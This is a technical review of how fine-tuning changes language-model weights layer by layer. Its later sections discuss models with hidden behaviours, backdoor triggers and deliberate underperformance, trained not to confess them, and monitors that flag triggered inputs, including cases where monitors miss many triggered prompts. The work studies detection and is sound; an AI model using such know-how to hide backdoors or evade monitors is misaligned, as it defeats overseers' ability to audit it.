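Billa's standard runs used lower learning rates in the early layers, which could have made their slopes artificially steep. This doesn't seem to have happened, because the slopes are similar in the equal-step runs, which started with the same rate in every layer. Lines fitted to the published profiles of the equal-step runs have slopes of 0.223 for OPT-125m and 0.126 for Pythia-160m, compared with 0.208 and 0.131 in the standard runs.

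With a single learning rate, AdamW should move most weights by similar amounts in every layer, unless gradients are much more consistent from step to step in some layers than in others. It is therefore hard to attribute the slopes in these runs to gradient size alone. Billa nevertheless concludes that a substantial part of the overall pattern comes from unequal gradients.

Another problem is that the control changed the models much more than standard training did, although Billa chose steps of 0.001 to produce about the same amount of representational change. In Pythia-160m, the average distance over the seven depths was 0.14 after standard training and 0.71 after the control. In OPT-125m, it was 0.07 and 0.18. Pythia could therefore have lost its slope partly because the steps were so large, especially since the distance has an upper limit. Standard training with a higher learning rate would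 help separate the two explanations.

The control also equalises the size of individual steps, not the final weight differences. Over the 15,625 steps of the equal-step runs, a layer whose steps pointed in random directions would finish with a relative change of about 0.125. If the steps all pointed the same way, its weights would move by more than 15 times their original size. Layers with more consistent gradients can therefore still end up further from the base model.

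For the larger models, Billa used batches of 8 in the standard runs and effectively 32 in the equal-step runs, so the fall in OPT-1.3B's slope and the rise in Pythia-1.4B's may depend partly on batch size.

### Equal weight changes have unequal effects

Despite these problems, the control shows that activations can change by very different amounts across layers that take equal relative steps. In OPT-125m, the distance under equal-step training rose from 0.092 near the input to 0.378 at the output. Much of this rise could come from changes accumulating from earlier layers.

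Liu and colleagues provide a way to estimate the accumulation. They analyse an untrained Pre-LN transformer in which every attention and MLP update has the same variance. If each set of weights receives a random change of the same size, the i-th update adds C/i to the squared difference in the normalised activations, where C is a constant. By the end of a model with N updates, the squared difference is

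C(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

A 12-layer model has 24 updates. If every layer changes equally, the formula predicts that the distance after the last layer will be about 1.6 times the distance after the first. In OPT-125m, the distance grew by a factor of about 4, so on this rough estimate, accumulation explains only part of the rise.

The same formula shows that equal weight changes can affect the output less when they occur in later layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so each new update makes up a smaller part of the total. In a 32-layer model, the first four layers would account for about 57% of the squared difference and the last 16 for 14%. *Mix-LN* (2024) makes the related argument that deeper layers in Pre-LN models contribute less to learning because the sum has grown large.

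Training makes the pattern less regular. Liu and colleagues' formula fitted random weight changes almost perfectly across models of different depths (R² = 0.99), but it fitted changes made by Adam less well (R² = 0.75). Wang also replaced layers of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with their base versions and measured how the resulting errors grew. In the middle layers, each layer multiplied the error by between 0.7 and 2.2. The increases were much larger at the first layer and in the last two to six layers, so the effect of a weight change in these trained models doesn't simply decline with depth.

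Billa's results don't directly explain the weight profiles of released chat and reasoning models. The experiments measured changes in activations, none of the tasks involved instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and the equal-step control covered only models with up to 1.4 billion weights. A more direct test would record each layer's step sizes and how well its gradients agree during instruction tuning. Researchers could then use the actual learning rates and weight decay to calculate how far random updates would have moved each layer, and compare that distance with the final weight difference.

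## Do the layers that change most matter most for the new behaviour?

In most experiments that have tested this, the size of a layer's change poorly predicts how much the new behaviour depends on that change. A large change can be in a direction that hardly affects the output, and one layer's change can often be undone without harm because changes in other layers have the same effect. The strongest published evidence for the opposite view comes from Llama-3.2-1B, where undoing the changes in the two most changed layers does the most damage, but a flaw in the test may account for much of that damage.

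### Estimating a layer's effect from its gradient

A layer's gradient G gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's weights. If the weights change slightly, the loss changes by about

Σ ⟨G_l, ΔW_l⟩ = Σ ‖G_l‖ ‖ΔW_l‖ cos φ_l

where l runs over the layers and φ_l is the angle between the layer's gradient and its weight change. The loss falls when the change points against the gradient. A ranking by Frobenius norm uses only ‖ΔW_l‖ and ignores the other two factors.

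Suppose layer A's change has a norm of 2, its gradient has a norm of 0.1, and the cosine between the change and the downhill direction is 0.01. The estimated fall in loss is 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002. Layer B's change has a norm of only 0.5, but its gradient has a norm of 1 and the cosine is 0.2, so the estimated fall is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1. That is 50 times the estimate for layer A, although layer B moved only a quarter as far.

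Cosines this small are realistic. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a random change typically has a cosine of about 0.0002 with the gradient, so a cosine of 0.01 is far larger than chance would typically produce.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes. For example, if the loss is (w − 1)² and training moves the single weight w from 0 to 1, the loss falls by 1. The estimated fall is 2 using the gradient at the start, which is −2, and 0 using the gradient at the end, which is 0. The second error matters in practice because a model trained until its loss stops falling has gradients close to zero on its training data. An estimate made from the finished model could therefore be close to zero for every layer.

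*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by following training step by step. It multiplies each weight's movement in a step by its average gradient at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle four times, and adds up the results. In the example above, even one such step gives the right answer, (−2 − 4 + 0) / 6 = −1. A weight that moves while its gradient is zero adds nothing to the total, however far it moves.

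In a small 20-layer image classifier trained from scratch, changes to the first and last layers consistently raised the loss over the whole of training, even though the network learned overall. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights improved the result.

The method requires the whole training path and gradients over all the training data, which researchers rarely have for a released language model. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) adapts the method to split the change in loss from one checkpoint to the next among directions in weight space, and corrects for the curvature of the loss.

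### Removing a change and transplanting it

Someone who has only a base model and its descendant can test mixtures of the two. Researchers also train selected layers from the start or estimate each layer's importance from gradients.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting | Returns a layer of the descendant to its base weights | The descendant needs that layer's change |
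| Transplanting | Puts the descendant's version of a layer into the base model | The change produces some of the behaviour without the other changes |
| Selective training | Trains only that layer, starting from the base model | The layer can learn the task when the others cannot change |
| Attribution | Multiplies gradients by differences in weights or activations | The layer probably affects the output |

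Reverting a layer tests whether its change is necessary for the new behaviour, and transplanting it tests whether the change is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite answers. For example, training might change only layers 5 and 20. If the new behaviour needs both changes, reverting either layer removes it, but transplanting only one doesn't produce it. If either change is enough on its own, reverting one layer leaves the behaviour intact, and transplanting one layer fully produces it. So even when reverting a layer has no effect, that layer's change may be enough to produce the behaviour.

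Gradients can also be misleading here. When the new behaviour requires changes to both layers, a small change to just one layer of the base model has no effect, so a first-order estimate computed at the base model assigns zero importance to both.

A successful transplant, like Shao and Wu's with the output projection of a 1.5B model, is more informative than a failed one. A combined model can fail just because weights from different checkpoints don't work together.

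### Early versions of the two tests

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced the reverting test for whole layers. They trained image classifiers from random weights, then reset one layer at a time to its initial values. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resetting the first layer greatly harmed performance, but resetting any later layer harmed it very little. They called the layers that could be reset with little harm "ambient". A layer's robustness to resetting had no obvious relation to how far its weights had moved, by either of two distance measures.

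Ambient layers could be reset only to their own starting weights. When Zhang and colleagues gave any layer of the small network new random weights, its accuracy fell to chance. The other layers had evidently learned to work with that layer's original random weights.

Resetting layers one at a time also doesn't show whether they can compensate for each other. In a 152-layer network, resetting a single block of layers raised the average error rate on a standard set of small photographs only from 8.5% to 8.7%. But resetting all the ambient blocks (those that tolerated being reset individually) at once seriously harmed performance. With a different grouping, the network could tolerate resetting about half its layers at once, so the damage depended on which layers the researchers reset together.

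Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, developed a transplanting test for individual weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a range of language tasks and copied a few of the new weights into the base model, which they call grafting:

W_graft = γ ⊙ W_descendant + (1 − γ) ⊙ W_base

Each entry of γ is 1 if the corresponding weight is copied and 0 otherwise. A short optimisation chooses γ to keep the task loss low. In the main runs, copying at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) gave more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy without retraining.

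That figure is a share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, not of its improvement over guessing. On QNLI, where guessing gets about half the answers right, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. So the graft kept about 91% of the improvement, which is still a lot for so few weights.

Choosing weights by how far they had moved worked much less well, especially when very few weights were chosen. Distance helped somewhat, because the optimisation started from the weights that had moved most and kept many of them. But the optimisation makes few changes to its starting set, so the fact that it kept those weights is weak evidence that they were the best choice.

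The result also depended on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they trained on a single task with AdamW, they could find a small set of weights that worked only if they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. Adam gives most weights steps of similar size, so it probably spreads what the model learns over more of them. Most current language models are trained with AdamW or a similar optimiser, so we shouldn't expect to find their new abilities in 0.01% of the weights.

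### Changes that a model can lose but that work alone

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, ran both tests on the same changes. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and fine-tuned the last six layers of its image half on several classification tasks. They then reverted one type of module at a time, or kept the changes in that type and reverted everything else. They measured what the kept changes achieved as a share of the full improvement:

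(accuracy of mixture − accuracy of base) / (accuracy of descendant − accuracy of base)

| Task | Points lost by reverting value and output projections | Points lost by reverting MLPs | Improvement from value and output projections alone | Improvement from MLPs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 0.0 | 1.4 | 81% | 99% |
| Satellite images | 1.0 | 2.4 | 87% | 96% |
| Flowers | 1.5 | 5.0 | 55% | 86% |
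| Aircraft | 6.1 | 12.7 | 43% | 68% |

On the charts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the changes to the value and output projections left accuracy at 98.5%, but keeping only those changes gave 82.2%, so the reverting test alone could have missed their effect. The last two columns add up to more than 100% on every task, so the effects of the two sets of changes partly overlap.

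Accuracy also didn't reflect all the harm done by reverting. Reverting the value and output projections reduced the average margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer on all the tasks. On the charts, the margin was evidently large enough that overall accuracy didn't fall.

Liao and colleagues included a control that many transplanting studies lack. They kept random sets of changed weights, each with as many weights per layer as the value and output projections. On every task, the value and output projections recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of the ten random sets, so the number of weights can't explain the difference. The size of the changes might explain it, because the random sets could have a smaller total norm. A control with equal norms would show whether the value and output projections did better because of their role or because they changed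 more.

### OLMo 2: the last layers move most, but others train better

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that the late layers of OLMo 2 13B changed most. It also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, which helps show whether the layers that changed most also matter most. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the 13B model's layers lowered the score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

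These differences are too small to rank the layers. Even if the test used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, 0.003 would be about 42 answers, and a single score would have a standard error of about 0.004. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the error, but probably not enough to separate 0.001 from 0.002. The paper relies more on a pattern across several tests and models, where middle layers tend to do better than those at either end. That pattern is more convincing than any single score, though MMLU is a poor test of what SFT taught. The weight profile also comes from a separate fine-tuning run, so the swaps don't directly test whether the changes in that profile matter.

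The selective training results are much clearer. The paper divides each model into five equal groups of layers and trains LoRA updates in one or more of these groups on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best choice of layers | Position of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | Second fifth |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | Second to fourth fifths |
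| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | Second and third fifths |

The paper describes the best layers of the 7B model as "upper-middle", but its code for them, 01000, marks the second fifth of the layers from the input, roughly layers 7 to 12 of 32. Their advantage of almost ten points is too large to be chance. The three-point leads in the two larger models are less certain, especially since each comes from the best of several settings.

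Training only the last layers worked badly. In the 1B model, training just the last fifth scored 0.135, compared with 0.19 for training all layers. For the 13B model, the paper also reports results from training each of ten smaller groups of layers, measured on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first group to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. Training the layers nearest the output therefore gave the worst result in the 13B model, even though those layers had changed most.

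This is good evidence against using the size of a change to choose which layers to train. It is weaker evidence about which layers hold what a model learns in ordinary SFT, since the last layers may contribute to the new behaviour even if they can't produce it alone. Training every layer may also have scored lower because its settings suited it less well, in which case the middle layers would look special partly because the baseline was poor. Bandarkar and colleagues' reversal test is more direct evidence about where the learned behaviour lies, since their mathematics models kept their scores after the changes to the last two layers, which had changed most, were undone.

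*DiaBlo* (2025), which proposes training only certain blocks of each weight matrix, reports a related experiment on Llama 3 8B. Training one quarter of the layers at a time gave these scores on GSM8K:

| Layers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.7% |
| 8–15 | 58.9% |
| 16–23 | 40.5% |
| 24–31 | 31.6% |

The last quarter was again the worst place to train, but the first quarter was the best here, whereas the first fifth did poorly in the larger OLMo 2 models. The advantage of middle layers may therefore depend on the model or the training method. Training late layers may work less well because a change near the output can only adjust what earlier layers have computed, while a change near the input can affect all the computation that follows.

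### Do larger changes in some layers predict larger gains?

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* analyses 1,070 models fine-tuned from 12 base models on ten datasets. On average, the raw weight change increased towards the output. At each depth, the researchers correlated the size of a model's weight change with its gain in average accuracy. The correlation was strongest about 60% of the way through the model, and they concluded that "the largest edits are not the most consequential ones".

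The number of models makes this one of the broadest comparisons available, but a correlation can't show which changes caused the improvement. A layer whose weights changed by the same amount in every run would have no correlation with accuracy, even if the model couldn't improve without that change. The datasets also differ, and if the more useful ones happen to produce larger changes in the middle layers, the correlation would appear even if those changes didn't cause the gains. Reverting the middle layers to their earlier weights in a sample of the models would test the conclusion.

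Some developers choose layers by how much they change. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) describes a method that expands parts of a model to learn a new task without damaging what it already knows. After a trial run of ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers rank the layers by how much they changed and expand only the top ones. Expanding nine or ten layers worked as well as expanding all of them and cut the trainable weights from about 60% of the full model to about 30%.

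This shows that a subset of layers is enough, but choosing them by rank may have contributed little. If nine or ten random layers worked equally well, the trial run would be unnecessary. A fair test would expand the same number of high-ranked, low-ranked and random layers, and repeat the random choice several times to measure how much the results vary.

### Changes in activations and attribution scores

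In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the layers that change most with those that contribute most to a task. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on datasets for sentiment analysis, translation and question answering. They measured changes in attention patterns and activations, but not in weights.

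They used edge attribution patching to find the important parts. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. The method runs the fine-tuned model on a normal text and on a copy with the key words masked. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the signal caused by masking by the gradient of the task score with respect to that signal. This is the same first-order estimate as before, applied to activations instead of weights.

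Li and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the signals on the 400 top-scoring edges with those from the masked text. This lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The scores therefore identify edges that matter more than random ones.

The high scores were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest scores. On another measure, activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of each model. Li and colleagues describe the relation between the size of a change and causal importance as weak, but they base this on plots of the layers and don't give a correlation coefficient.

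Their attribution scores also measure something different from a reverting test. They show which parts the finished model uses for a task, including parts that worked equally well before fine-tuning. An early layer that already recognised words such as "tedious" in the base model could be essential for judging film reviews without needing to change. We would therefore expect only a weak match between attribution and change if fine-tuning mostly connects existing abilities to a new task. To find out which changes matter, a researcher could multiply the gradients by the weight differences, or revert the layers one by one and in groups.

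### Llama-3.2-1B: a possible exception

Wang tested whether a layer's weights can return smoothly to those of the base model. For each layer of an instruct model, Wang blended the two sets of weights in ten steps,

W(α) = αW_base + (1 − α)W_instruct

and left the other layers alone. At each step, Wang measured the loss on passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

In this test, the two layers of Llama-3.2-1B that changed most were also the two where blending noticeably raised the loss. The loss rose by 0.15 nats in the first layer and 2.76 nats in the last, but hardly at all in the layers between them. A nat is a unit of loss, and an increase of 2.76 nats means that the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 16.

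However, another of Wang's results suggests that the last layer's increase is partly an artefact. Blending all 16 layers at once raised the loss from 3.22 to 5.91 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 370. Once the blend is complete, every layer has its base weights, so the model should predict text about as well as the base model, but that probability is far too low for a working model of this kind.

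The blending probably covered only the layers. The mixture would then have kept the instruct model's embedding, final normalisation and output head, which may not work with the base model's last layer. The total increase of 2.69 nats is about the same as the increase from the last layer alone, so this mismatch could explain both. If so, the test shows that the last layer has to match the parts after it, but not that it holds what instruction tuning taught. Running the complete base model on the same passages would show how much of the increase comes from mixing the two models.

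Loss on WikiText is also a poor measure of instruction tuning, so we can't use it to identify which layers enable a model to follow instructions. Wang ran the same test on instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Returning any single layer to its base weights raised the loss by at most 0.0062 nats, and returning all the layers lowered it by 0.04 to 0.09. Instruction tuning had made these models slightly worse at predicting encyclopedia text, so undoing it looked like an improvement.

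### Replacing the least changed layers

Wang also looked for layers that two models could share to save memory, replacing instruct layers with base ones if they were similar enough. In Mistral-7B, all 32 layers qualified. Replacing them all barely changed the MMLU score (61.1% before and 61.5% after), but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. When Wang gave the resulting model 12 ordinary prompts, it tended to continue the text as a base model would instead of following the instruction. The MMLU score did not reflect this loss of the behaviour that instruction tuning was meant to add.

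In Llama-3.2-1B, the least changed layers do not appear to matter least. Only six of its 16 layers met a strict threshold for similarity to the base model. Returning those six to their base weights lowered the MMLU score from 48.3% to 39.9%, a drop much larger than the error in each score. Instruction tuning had raised the score by no more than about nine points, so this removed nearly all of the gain.

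These layers presumably include ones that looked unimportant in the WikiText test. Either they matter for MMLU and not for predicting encyclopedia text, or the model can lose any one of their changes but not all six at once. Wang didn't also replace six of the most changed layers, so the experiment can't show which group matters more. But it does show that a small relative change doesn't reliably mean a layer is unimportant.

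Gemma-2-2B gave a similar result. Replacing the 12 layers most similar to the base model lowered its MMLU score from 56.9% to 51.7%. This result is harder to interpret because some of those layers rank among the most changed if we measure relative change instead of cosine similarity.

### Late layers that depend on earlier changes

The late-layer swaps by Zhou explain why reverting and transplanting can give such different pictures of the same layers. Putting the descendant's late layers into the base model is a transplant, and Δ_B is its effect on the margin between the two models' preferred tokens. Taking them out of the descendant is a reversion, and the margin lost is Δ_D. The difference,

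C = Δ_D − Δ_B

is positive when the late layers work better with the earlier changes. It is zero when they work equally well without them. It is negative when the late layers achieve more in the base model, as they might if the earlier changes already do part of their job.

Zhou compared seven models descended from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, replacing layers 19 to 31 each time (counting from 0).

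| Descendant | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3, after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 1.73 |
| Tulu 3, final | 2.20 |

All seven models started from the same weights, so the architecture and the order of the neurons can't explain the differences. For most of them, the late layers would look much more important in a reverting test than in a transplanting test. For OpenMath2, the two tests would give similar results, with a slightly larger effect from transplanting.

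The three versions of Tulu 3 are successive checkpoints, and the late layers depended more on earlier layers with each checkpoint. This could mean that later stages of training build on changes made in earlier stages. But the token pairs that Zhou scored also differ between models, because each pair comes from the first point where a model disagrees with the base. A model with more confident predictions may also have larger logit differences throughout. The table is therefore stronger evidence that descendants vary than of how much they vary.

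Further training doesn't always create such a dependence. Zhou continued training Llama-3.1-8B on code in one run and on biomedical text in another. Both models became almost 5% better at predicting new text from their own field, yet C was close to zero on the 1,400 general prompts. For the biomedical model, C rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts. So the role of a layer's change can depend on the test text as well as on the other layers.

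In the five pairs of base and instruct models that Zhou studied separately, C averaged 1.67 logits when the swap began 40% of the way through the model, and 0.34 when it covered only the last layer. Even the effect of a single layer's change depended on how training had changed the earlier layers, which cannot be determined by measuring that layer's own weights.

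## Can weight changes reveal what a model was trained on?

A weight difference can reveal a good deal about what a model learned, but mostly through the direction of the changes, which is lost when layers are ranked by how much they changed. In the toxicity experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, for example, adding the weight difference to GPT-2 Large makes the model more toxic, while subtracting it makes the model less toxic. Reversing the sign of every entry doesn't affect any layer's norm, so the ranking of layers is the same for both models even though their toxicity changes in opposite directions.

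### Why the direction carries information

Suppose a matrix W receives the input x for one training token, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for W is then gxᵀ. After plain gradient descent on many tokens,

ΔW = −η(g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + …)

The weight difference therefore combines the inputs the matrix received with the output changes that would have lowered the loss. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that if every step used the same input x, the difference would respond only to the direction of x. The norm of ΔW would not identify x. Adam rescales each entry, so the formula is only approximate for most language models.

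The size of a weight change can also suggest the wrong explanation for a change in behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited the strength of one direction in a model's weights to alter its behaviour, then fine-tuned the model. In some runs much of the old behaviour came back. But fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%, even though it had moved the weights 2.9 times as far along the edited direction as along random ones. Nearly all the movement was at right angles to the change that would have reversed the edit.

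### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own training. They first made 4,760 small, separate LoRA updates to the same base model. Each update made the model mention a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then applied 4,660 of these updates one at a time, together with the new adapter, and asked "What topic were you trained on?" They trained the adapter to give the correct answer, leaving all other weights fixed.

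They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 topics without giving it the codes. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the real topic).

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Guessing from 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |
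| Adapter, on models with all weights fine-tuned | 2.75 | 4.58 |

The adapter did about as well as a method that was given the code, but when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code's three digits, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. The adapters also didn't transfer between tasks. On Qwen3-4B, one trained to summarise news stories scored 4.22 on that task but only 1.22 on hidden topics. An auditor would therefore need a rough idea of what to look for before training the adapter.

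In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent using the adapter found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was correct. But the adapter also reports behaviours that models don't have. It reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform, compared with 33.0% for two models that do.

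In both projects, the adapter learned to report behaviours that the researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied the side effects of fine-tuning in 213 publicly available models. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests had changed, then trained an adapter to report whether the model had become safer or riskier. Their adapter receives the outputs of the base weights, Wx, and the update, ΔWx, as separate inputs. It also worked on fine-tuned models and types of harm that were absent from its training data.

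The verdict depended mainly on the output of the base weights in the late MLPs, which fine-tuning had left unchanged.

### The maps of 100 weight differences

Goel and colleagues also mapped the Frobenius norm of each test update on Qwen3-4B across seven module types in all 36 layers. The updates were generally larger in the later half of the model, but the maps varied by topic. They take this as a sign that the adapter probably doesn't read its answer from one fixed place in the weights.

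The maps may differ for reasons other than topic, since each update also had its own secret code and each topic has only one map. A researcher could test whether size alone identifies a topic by repeating the training for each topic and giving a classifier only the norms. Although each map has only 252 norms for an update of about two million weights, the norms could still help distinguish broad kinds of training, as the contrast between mathematics and language training in the early value projections suggests.

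Goel and colleagues rescaled the norms separately for each type of module, so the maps can't show which modules changed most overall. A key projection with a bright cell changed a lot compared with other key projections, but it may have changed less than a down projection with a dark cell. For the same reason, adding up the cells in a row doesn't measure how much a whole layer changed.

The adapter was also more active in the later half, but adapters don't necessarily work best where they are most active. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters that each modified just one layer of Qwen3-14B, and these worked better the closer that layer was to the middle. They suggest that an adapter has to act early enough for the remaining layers to use its effect. Their model and tasks were different from those of Goel and colleagues, but the result is a reason not to rely on the size of an adapter's weights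 when choosing a layer for reading a weight difference.

### Monitoring activations along the main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to raise an alarm when a model receives an unusual input. They work with the attention output projection and the MLP down projection, the two modules that write to the residual stream. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights and find the 20 strongest output directions in each ΔW, meaning those with the largest singular values.
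2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measure the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
3. Record the highest and lowest values for each direction, separately for the user's text and the model's replies.
4. Flag any later input that produces a value outside these ranges.

They monitor every layer except the last three, which they leave out for numerical stability. A 32-layer model therefore has 1,160 directions.

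They also derive an upper limit on the false alarm rate. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given range and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 2,320 ranges, so after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 10%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because unusual inputs tend to fall outside many ranges at once.

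The table gives the main results. The backdoored models answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. The last three models were trained to suppress particular knowledge or harmful output, and the method should flag prompts about that content.

| Model | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
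| Four other LoRA backdoors | 97.0–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Three types of backdoor, all weights trained | 93.1–100% | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor from poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter knowledge suppressed | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking knowledge suppressed | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Harmful output suppressed | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

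Zhong and Raghunathan describe the backdoor results as 93% to 100% across nine setups, but the first row of the table is an exception. They suggest the method missed many cases because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. Common words can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the training with rarer triggers, the method flagged 52.5% of prompts before the reply but still only 69.7% by the end of it.

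They also tested a detector that uses only the size of the difference between the two models' activations. On five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, it caught 97.4%, 96.5%, 11.5%, 51.8% and 19.8% of the triggered prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Their own method caught between 98.7% and 100%, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The detector measured activations, so this doesn't directly test a ranking of weight changes, but it shows how many triggered prompts a monitor can miss when it ignores direction.

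The most useful direction can also be a weaker one in an early layer. In one of these models, the twelfth strongest direction in layer 4's output projection cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. An auditor who examined only the strongest direction in each layer would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan chose this direction as an illustration, so it doesn't show that early layers are generally better.

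### Training data or changed behaviour?

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to look for unexpected behaviour in three instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then wrote a short description of what those conversations had in common. Emoji appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions linked to emoji was therefore not a reliable guide to how often a model used them.

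OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare the descriptions with the data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the examples, yet three directions matched them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7%, but no directions matched it. Mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% and matched 15 directions, or 1.5% of the total. They reasonably suggest that some data has little effect on a model's behaviour. The method may therefore be better at finding what training changed than at reconstructing the training set.

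However, it can find only behaviour that appears in the conversations it examines. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the directions may still be there, but the most extreme examples won't show what they do. By contrast, the adapter from Goel and colleagues can report a hidden topic without being given the trigger.

### Comparing an update with known examples

Researchers can use weight arithmetic to check a model for a trait without finding a prompt that triggers it. They fine-tune two copies of a model on answers to the same simple questions, using answers that show the trait, such as cruelty, for one copy and answers that show its opposite for the other. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction w for the trait and removes much of what the copies have in common, such as the format of the answers. The researchers then calculate the cosine similarity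 between w and the weight difference τ of the model they want to check.

In tests on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, this cosine distinguished all but a few of the harmful updates from the control updates. It worked better on LoRA updates than on updates to all the weights. However, an auditor has to think of the trait in advance and can do little with a single number.

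A comparison over the whole model depends partly on the size of the change in each layer, because

cos(τ, w) = Σ a_l b_l c_l

where c_l is the cosine within layer l, and a_l and b_l are the norms of that layer's part of τ and w, each divided by the norm of the whole. If a layer has 1% of the squared change in both, even perfect agreement there adds only 0.01 to the total. An auditor could avoid this by comparing the updates one layer at a time, though with more comparisons some would look similar by chance.

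With enough labelled updates, a classifier can learn the relevant directions by itself. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes early attempts to predict which data sources a language model's LoRA update came from. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on the singular values and directions of every matrix that LoRA modified. They measured how often it scored an update with a given attribute above one without it, which would be 50% of the time for random guessing. The transformer reached 89.6% for image generators trained on photographs of faces, but only 61.3% for language models trained on text expressing different emotions. On those language models, the four other classifiers they compared were close to chance.

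Han and colleagues predicted a model's performance much more accurately than the content of its training data. For LoRA updates to Llama-3.2-3B trained on school science questions with different settings, their accuracy predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average. A weight difference can therefore clearly show how well training worked even when it is hard to tell what the training data contained.

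### Reading the topic from activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, identify the subject of fine-tuning without examining the weights. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They convert these averages into related words, and also add the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. With the averages added, a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, writes about cakes in reply to an unrelated request.

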